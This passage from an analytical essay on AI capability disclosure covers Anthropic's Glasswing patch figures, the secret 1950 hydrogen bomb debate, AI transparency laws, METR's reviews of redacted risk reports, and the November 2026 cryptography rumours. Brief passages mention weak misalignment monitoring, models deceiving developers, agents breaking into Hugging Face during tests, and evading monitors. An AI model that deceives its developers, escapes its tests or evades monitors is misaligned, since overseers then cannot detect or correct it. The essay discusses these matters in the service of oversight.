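| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. The two figures cover different mixes of flaws, but they are not evidence that repairs were catching up.

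Anthropic also had a backlog. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had reached maintainers by the checked route, which leaves more than 4,000. Some of those duplicated known flaws, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported. During the defender-first window, nobody had told the maintainers of that software which flaws to fix.

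Sending the reports faster wouldn't necessarily have helped. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

If the average report had been with its maintainer for three months, a patched share of 12% would imply an *m* of roughly 0.5 a year, which matches the slowest row of the earlier table. A half-year window would then protect about 18% of the flaws. The three months is a guess, and the true rate may be higher because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even though users still have to install it.

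Six months was also about the longest head start Anthropic could count on, because in June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Open-weight models usually trail the leading models by six or seven months. If that held for an advance as large as Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded an equivalent around the time of the November count.

### What the critics got right

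The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. The dashboard has partly addressed the second complaint by listing a cryptographic hash for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but outsiders can't yet examine most of the findings behind the hashes.

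The most persistent outside critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws. These are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only some of the open-source findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly reported 217 as the result of the whole project, when Mozilla alone had fixed 271. Anthropic's own total for open-source patches was 629, though Garrity fairly points out that the company's two sets of figures don't match.

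*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives stronger evidence on quality. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, but the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. A maintainer with a few free hours a week can easily spend all of them on reports like these.

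Garrity also found signs that waiting was risky. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, which he attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in the queue. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice, and Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the duplicates probably didn't all accumulate in those two months. But if even a few hundred are independent discoveries, criminals with good tools could have found some of those flaws too.

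By November, Garrity had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had plenty of easier targets. The count also excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't published. Still, it suggests that finding a flaw often isn't enough to cause harm, so a raw count of flaws overstates both the danger and the protection.

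In October, when Anthropic announced more help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who was left out

Few of the original partners came from power, water or health care, although in August Axios listed hospitals and water plants among the likely targets. The June expansion added more organisations from these sectors. Even then, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

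The project also protects people outside its member organisations, because many members make software that others use. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing benefits too, provided it installs the update. But the hospital gets no such help with old medical equipment whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

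Defenders outside the project couldn't easily do the same work with ordinary versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work, because the skills needed to fix a flaw also help people exploit it. In a test of 50 tasks described by The Hacker News, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for vetted users at the lowest access level (meant for purely defensive work), and none for users one level up. Access therefore depends heavily on vetting, which favours organisations with the staff to apply for it.

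Anthropic has also tried giving customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security, a product for business customers, now uses the newer Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't give the model other instructions. This widens access with less risk of misuse, but it doesn't help an organisation that runs other companies' software and can't see the code.

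Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects through a service launched in October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service accepts established projects that matter to many users' security, and new ones don't usually qualify. It is also meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since more reports would only add to the backlog of a maintainer who is already behind, but it means that some of the projects in most trouble get the least from the service. They need people to write and test patches more than they need another list of flaws. Anthropic has put $35 million in credits towards organisations that help maintainers, although the credits pay for the use of Claude and not for a maintainer's time.

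The US government has set up its own channel, Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July. This clearing house checks AI-assisted findings, ranks them and passes them to government agencies and infrastructure operators. Commey notes that the White House gave no figures on repairs, though it said Gold Eagle had begun taking in findings.

Everyone else has had to rely on public notice. In May Anthropic advised organisations to test and install updates faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed logs to help spot intruders. It admitted that none of this advice was new. An organisation can follow all of it without access to Mythos Preview or any list of flaws, and much of it works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. A hospital's network staff have probably been asking for these things for years, and a public warning gives them a better chance of getting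 the money.

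## How secrecy affects the way governments decide

When only the government has received a warning about a dangerous AI capability, a hospital's network staff can't cite it, and nobody outside government can question what officials do about it. Supporters of public checks argue that officials make worse decisions when so few people can correct them, and that people who know about a danger gain power over those who don't.

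Suppose that in August 2026 OpenAI had told only the White House about Astra. Only a few presidential advisers, one or two intelligence agencies and some technical staff might have known. They could have restricted the model, for example by banning its export, or directed OpenAI to use it for government work. They could also have classified the finding or funded a crash programme to build something stronger. American law has precedents for several of these steps. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president require companies to fill government orders before others.

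OpenAI could have objected to a restriction, but it would have had little reason to dispute evidence that made its model look powerful. Competitors, independent researchers and judges couldn't have disputed the evidence because they wouldn't have known about it.

An error in the evidence is more likely to be noticed when more people read it. Suppose each qualified reader has a 5% chance of noticing the error. If they work independently, there is a 66% chance that eight readers all miss it (0.95⁸), but only a 0.6% chance that 100 readers do. Officials who rely on the same briefing aren't independent, so adding more of them helps less than in this example. Publishing a claim also helps little if the data behind it stay secret.

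Some errors also benefit the people who hold the secret. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that groups with privileged information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. They think the technology industry's lobbying about a race with China resembles this, though they acknowledge that some of the people involved believe what they say.

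Secrecy may give companies and agencies too much power even if no one lies. A company that briefs officials decides what to tell them, and officials without their own experts may come to depend on it. An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw may prefer to use it rather than get it fixed. Voters can't object to either arrangement if they don't know about it.

In Ding's model, a confidential report is useful because it doesn't provoke the rival laboratory. But its recipients in the model can only protect themselves, whereas a government can also start a race.

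### The hydrogen bomb decision

In early 1950, the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb after an almost entirely secret debate. Physicists had discussed such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942. It would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms. It could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, but nobody knew how to build it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Several scientists and officials then pressed for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They included the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme.

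The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they unanimously advised against making it. They argued that the weapon's destructive power had no clear limit, so it would mainly be a means of killing civilians, and that the United States could already answer a Soviet attack with atomic bombs. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written that he reluctantly leaned toward making it.

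Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test.

The committee also recommended declassifying enough for the government to state its policy publicly. The statement would explain how destructive the weapon would be and could mention that it would burn deuterium, a form of hydrogen. It would leave out how to ignite the fuel and the expected role of tritium, another form of hydrogen. The government made no such statement.

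The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman then referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The three met as a group only twice. Meanwhile, the military chiefs sent Truman a memorandum in favour of the bomb, and he told an aide that it made sense. When the three men saw him on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. The meeting took about seven minutes. Historians usually estimate that about a hundred people took part in the whole debate.

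The public knew only fragments. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the weapon on television while complaining that scientists couldn't keep secrets. Newspapers picked up his remark about two weeks later. By January columnists were reporting a dispute, but they couldn't report the committee's full reasoning because its report stayed classified until the mid-1970s. Truman's announcement was a few sentences long and didn't mention that his scientific advisers had objected.

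The secrecy continued after the decision. In March 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, although he had used physics that was already public. The commission also had 3,000 printed copies destroyed.

Secrecy kept most Americans out of the debate over the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing one. The Soviet government knew more about the project than American voters did. Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had passed on the plutonium bomb's design, had also worked on the Super and told the Soviets about it. Soviet physicists had been studying thermonuclear weapons since at least 1948. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a design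 comparable to the American one.

### What openness might have changed

Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme before anyone knew that Teller's original design wouldn't work. Later in 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the design would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated, and then that the fuel probably wouldn't keep burning. Teller and Ulam found a workable design in early 1951. Bethe later criticised Teller for leading the country into the programme on the basis of calculations he must have known were incomplete.

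A public debate might not have exposed the error sooner. Checking the design took classified data and months of calculation, so the people best placed to do it already had access. Outsiders could more easily have questioned the policy, for instance by asking why the government hadn't tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

Historians have criticised the decision on several grounds. The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in 1961 that Truman took the smallest step that would keep his options open, and so avoided deciding what kind of nuclear strategy the country needed. Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. Even if the Soviets had tested first, he thought, the Americans could have caught up before the lead mattered, and very large atomic bombs would have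 protected them in the meantime. McGeorge Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988) faults the government for not seriously exploring a ban on tests. Bundy wasn't neutral, since he had worked for a panel that proposed postponing the first American test in 1952.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway is more sceptical that restraint would have worked. Stalin wanted the weapon and distrusted American motives. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, also thought Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If they are right, an open debate might well have ended in the same race. Most Americans also approved of Truman's decision once he announced it.

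The case is better evidence about the quality of the decision than about its outcome. Truman never had to answer his advisers' objections in public, and the advisers couldn't appeal to anyone else without breaking the law. Insiders who dissented also took a personal risk. When the government moved to withdraw Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

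### What current rules make public

Modern rules for AI developers combine publication with confidential reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

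| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Officials only | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Full framework, a risk report on each model, and serious incidents |
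| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of these rules requires a developer to warn the public as soon as it finds a dangerous capability. SB 53's "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, loss of control or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A test that shows a model can break into hardened systems isn't such an incident. The developer must publish a summary of its assessment when it releases the model. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to publish its finding about Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before release.

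Before a model is released, SB 53 relies on summaries of the risks from its internal use, which the largest developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the state's public records law doesn't cover them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incident reports with the developers' names removed, which will give the public some idea of how often incidents happen.

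Developers can also cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish under SB 53. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without compromising trade secrets or security, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office sees much more information from AI companies than the public does. This could work well if the office has enough specialists to question what companies send it. But citizens can judge whether it asked the right questions only from the published summaries.

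Congress had not enacted a federal equivalent by December 2026. President Biden issued an order in 2023 under the Defense Production Act that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, mentioned in a letter of 4 December 2026 that Amodei had that week published five principles for AI safety legislation.

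### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

Readers can rarely tell whether a company's redactions hide anything important. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has compared public and private versions of Anthropic's evidence, and there were important differences between them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, assesses the danger from the company's models, including the danger that they would act against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR, using the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently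 ruling out misalignment".

METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to know it. METR's review partly corrected this without publishing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method.

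In November METR published a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers.

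Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public and METR about the speed-up in August. Anthropic's public report said it was less than a factor of two. Its private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numbers are close, but the public wording left out most of the uncertainty. This omission mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

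Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Details of how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, so revealing them is much riskier than revealing only that the pace doubled. But White also called the information "highly commercially sensitive", and outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have withheld without a commercial interest.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues for publishing as much of the evidence about risk as possible, for three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, since private sharing between competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies would gain little from faster AI but would share the harm if it went wrong, so they may weigh speed and safety differently. Published evidence also lets others judge whether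 the evaluators did a good job.

The first reason also applies to dangerous information, because competitors read the same documents for ideas about making better models. Internal data on which research tasks AI has sped up could help them directly. An example of a monitor missing bad behaviour would rarely help them train a stronger model, although it might help someone evade the monitor. Fear of a race is therefore a better reason for the November redactions than for hiding weak monitoring.

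### Models that stay inside the company

A company can go further and never release the model. Madison Mills of Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some believed the problems could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and may not represent the companies' staff as a whole.

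Anthropic already had one model that it didn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used Model 2 heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains without planning to release, so the decision not to release it wasn't necessarily about safety. The public knew about the model only because Anthropic included it in its August report.

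Keeping a model internal makes it much harder for competitors to distill and for criminals to misuse. It is less effective against theft, and it doesn't protect anyone from a model that its own developer can't control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's tests. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In its August report, the company also judged its own use of its models more likely than customers' use to lead to the kind of catastrophe it was assessing.

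Internal use also concentrates power. A company whose models speed up its research can pull ahead of competitors while customers and independent testers see only its older models. If few outsiders know what the best model can do, governments will depend on the company's account. Mills spoke to employees who already feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The laws cover internal models unevenly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but the regular summaries go only to officials. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that its rules for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that generates training data for a commercial product might not qualify. Unless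 regulators read the exception narrowly, a company could avoid some disclosure by using its most dangerous model only internally.

The public might also find out from employees. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. That protection doesn't cover people who go to a journalist.

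### When publicity makes decisions worse

Truman blamed publicity for leaving him little choice about the hydrogen bomb. According to Lilienthal's diary, he said on 31 January that the government could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson hadn't mentioned the weapon on television. Truman said there had been so much talk since then, in Congress and elsewhere, that he had to go ahead.

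Voters who hear of a rival's weapon may demand a matching one before anyone has examined the alternatives. That danger is real, even though politicians often exaggerate how little choice they had and Truman already favoured the bomb. In this case voters had heard only about the weapon, and leaks seldom include the best arguments for restraint. The public statement that the advisers proposed would have given voters the arguments against the weapon too.

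Truman's announcement may also have hurried the Soviets. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks later, the Soviet government ordered an expanded effort on its own hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one for at least two years, so the announcement can't have started the programme, but it may have made the programme a higher priority.

Fear of panic is another common reason for secrecy. Sociologists who study disasters have found that people panic less often than officials expect and usually try to help each other. Financial runs are different because each depositor can have a sensible reason to withdraw money before the others do. If officials learned that a model could break into banks' payment systems, they would have good reason to let the banks fix the systems before telling the public. A delay of days or weeks for that purpose is easier to defend than keeping the danger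 secret indefinitely.

Publicity can also expose how a government knows something. In September 1949 Truman told the public that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion, but not that American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it. The Soviets still learned that the United States could detect their tests. Codebreaking had helped identify Fuchs as a spy, and the United States kept that source secret for decades. Evidence about a foreign AI project would often come from similar sources, so officials may have to publish a conclusion without most of it.

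Governments can have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, but they can easily misuse them. A government that exaggerates a foreign threat can always say the proof is too sensitive to show.

### Checks short of full publication

Legislative committees are the traditional compromise between secrecy and public debate. In 1949, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had access to nuclear secrets and knew about the dispute over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, became one of the bomb's strongest supporters and urged Truman to build it. The committee brought elected officials into the debate but couldn't include their voters, and it added to the pressure for a race.

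By contrast, the British House of Commons committee that wrote to Anthropic in November 2026 could discuss METR's findings in public but hadn't seen the evidence behind them. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power to make a foreign company hand them over.

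Inspectors with legal powers would be harder to refuse. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

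The objection is strong if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but weaker if its job is to find things out. The October review made public something unflattering that was not in Anthropic's own report, and a regulator with full legal powers but no AI specialists might have missed it. An evaluator would be more reliable still if a law guaranteed its access and someone other than the company decided disputes over redactions.

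METR has also found a simple way to make secrecy less misleading. It negotiates the right to state whether redacted information was important to its conclusions, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important was missing except where noted. In a November report, METR told readers that they were missing most of the best evidence.

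Finally, a government or company could set a date for publishing what it withholds. The Advisory Committee's report on the Super came out about 25 years after the decision, far too late to inform voters. Evidence about AI could come out much sooner. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a year-old account of what a model could do would seldom help competitors much. Training methods might need to stay secret longer, and details of unpatched flaws should stay secret until the flaws are fixed.

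SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but doesn't require them to release those versions afterwards. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld evidence at the start, as Anthropic did with software flaws, so that readers could later check that nobody had altered it. The hash wouldn't show whether the developer had left something out from the beginning, so an inspector would have to check that at the time.

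## Announcing a danger without publishing the method

A developer or government can also announce that a danger exists and say what to do about it without revealing how it was found. The cryptographer Yu Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University recommended this in November 2026, when people were speculating that an AI company had broken a widely used cipher. Yu said that a company with a practical attack should reveal that the attack exists, withhold the details and allow "a grace period to migrate to risk-free infrastructure" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

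Most defenders don't need the method. A bank that has to replace its encryption needs to know which products to replace, what to buy instead and how soon to switch, but not the mathematics of the attack. A few specialists do need the method, because anyone designing the replacement has to make sure it doesn't have the same weakness, and anyone writing a repair has to test it against the real attack.

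Even if the method is withheld, rivals learn that success is possible. By the logic of the stopping model, this information is most useful to a rival that doubted it. A partly false rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes.

### Remedies that give little away

A remedy reveals less than a patch for a single software flaw if it protects against many possible flaws or if people already had good reasons to adopt it.

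Suppose a rival knows that one of 12 ciphers has a weakness and needs a month to examine each. Checking them one at a time, it will find the weakness after 6.5 months on average. Advice to replace all 12 doesn't shorten this search. If the announcer adds that six are safe, the average falls to 3.5 months, and if the announcer names the weak one, the search takes one month. Identifying safe ciphers therefore helps the rival, although defenders may need that information to know what they can still rely on.

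A nearly ideal remedy already existed for a weakness in today's public-key cryptography. Governments and companies were already replacing those methods because a large quantum computer could break them, and the US standards agency, NIST, had been issuing post-quantum standards since 2024. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Google moved up its recommended deadline for adopting them to 2029. Telling people to speed up an existing plan doesn't single out any one cipher, though the urgency is still a clue that a weakness may have been found.

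### The rumours of November

AI companies had already published some attacks on cryptography in full. In July 2026 Anthropic described how Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK would need keys twice as large to stay as secure, which removed much of its appeal. Because HAWK was only a candidate, publishing the attack put few people at risk and probably kept others from adopting a scheme that was weaker than they believed.

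Research on attacks against ciphers already in use was handled differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been in talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the public did not learn of this for months.

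On 16 November Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices. Over the next two weeks rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it didn't concern RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information about a practical threat. Elon Musk said that he too had heard RSA might have been broken.

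An attempt to prepare for the news made the speculation worse. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which listed a statement as "Forthcoming". He then had to explain that he hadn't meant the post as an announcement or a hint. On the morning of Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a common version of the cipher. Tangermann's headline turned this into a warning that RSA "may have been cracked".

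It isn't clear which secret the rumours came from. Several people outside Anthropic had received the lattice results, and the timing suggests that one of them talked. But the companies and the government were also discussing weaknesses in ciphers already in use, and the rumours may have drawn on both.

A company with a secret to protect has trouble correcting false rumours. If it denies the false ones, people will notice when it declines to deny a true one. If it stays silent, as Anthropic did when a reporter asked about these rumours, the false ones spread. A short public statement in mid-November, saying that Anthropic would soon publish a theoretical result about post-quantum cryptography, might have prevented much of the confusion with little harm, because the company published the whole method two weeks later anyway.

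### The lattice papers and the review group

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. This kind of cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in a space with hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns allow smaller keys. One paper reported that an internal version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to exploit those patterns. The other three supported the security of lattice cryptography.

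The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than in earlier attacks as *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice, increases. The computation for earlier attacks grows roughly like 2^*n*, while the new attack's grows more like *n*^(log *n*) if the number of blocks stays the same. If we ignore all other factors and use base-2 logarithms, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises 2^*n* from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises *n*^(log *n*) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

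But the factors left out are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, which makes it much slower than earlier attacks. NIST's standards also get stronger by adding blocks while *n* stays at 256, so the favourable growth doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but couldn't say whether they would ever make it practical.

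CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old ciphers far more easily. It also recommended combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace any one scheme. Organisations can follow this advice without knowing which cipher will fail next.

The group had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia, serving in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website didn't explain how it would choose what to review or whether it had any formal authority. Weis said the group was independent of Anthropic. It still depends on companies to bring it their results, although in this case anyone could compare its assessment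 with the published papers.

The assessment covers only the lattice results. CIRG also urged AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would help defenders, since a cipher that has survived a long search for weaknesses deserves more trust. But leaving out one cipher would suggest that the company had found a way to break it, just as leaving out one model's hacking score would suggest that the model was dangerous.

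### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported a faster move.

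Operators may have to act immediately even when there is no immediate threat. Many readers thought these messages conflicted, but a simple rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why they don't. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the cipher will take *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable too soon, because attackers can copy encrypted data and decrypt it later. With *x* = 10, *y* = 5 and *z* = 12, this will happen to everything people encrypt with the old cipher from the end of year 2 until the end of year 5. Replacing the cipher in two years instead of five would prevent this, even though the attack is 12 years away.

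The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data. It also warned that some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so a careless purchase this year could leave a weakness that takes years to remove.

More serious confusion arose because Anthropic had just published an attack on the same standards that the agencies now wanted everyone to adopt faster. Anthropic had said that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research or something else. A reader could easily have concluded that the government was recommending broken standards. NIST (2026) stated the next day that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. But its statement began with "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", which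 did little to distinguish the two reports.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. So withholding details also did harm, some of it to people whose systems may not have been affected.

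The NSA's guidance shows how people can search even cautious advice for clues. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use, and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The list of methods to remove, where someone might start looking for the weak cipher, is a poor guide to it. The NSA doesn't approve any of those methods for these networks, so it had reason to want them gone anyway, and it didn't say that anyone had weakened them.

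### The joint statement and what it withheld

The Financial Times reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were behind the warning, and the companies confirmed it two days later. They cleared up the main confusion by stating that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

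| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | US officials | The companies' fast progress, and later the weaknesses themselves |
| 16 November | Several outside cryptographers | The lattice results |
| 30 November | Everyone | The lattice results in full, with proofs |
| 2 December | Everyone | AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use |
| Early December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | A briefing from the NSA |
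| 5 December | Everyone | Who found the weaknesses, and that they are mathematical |

The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings internally and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

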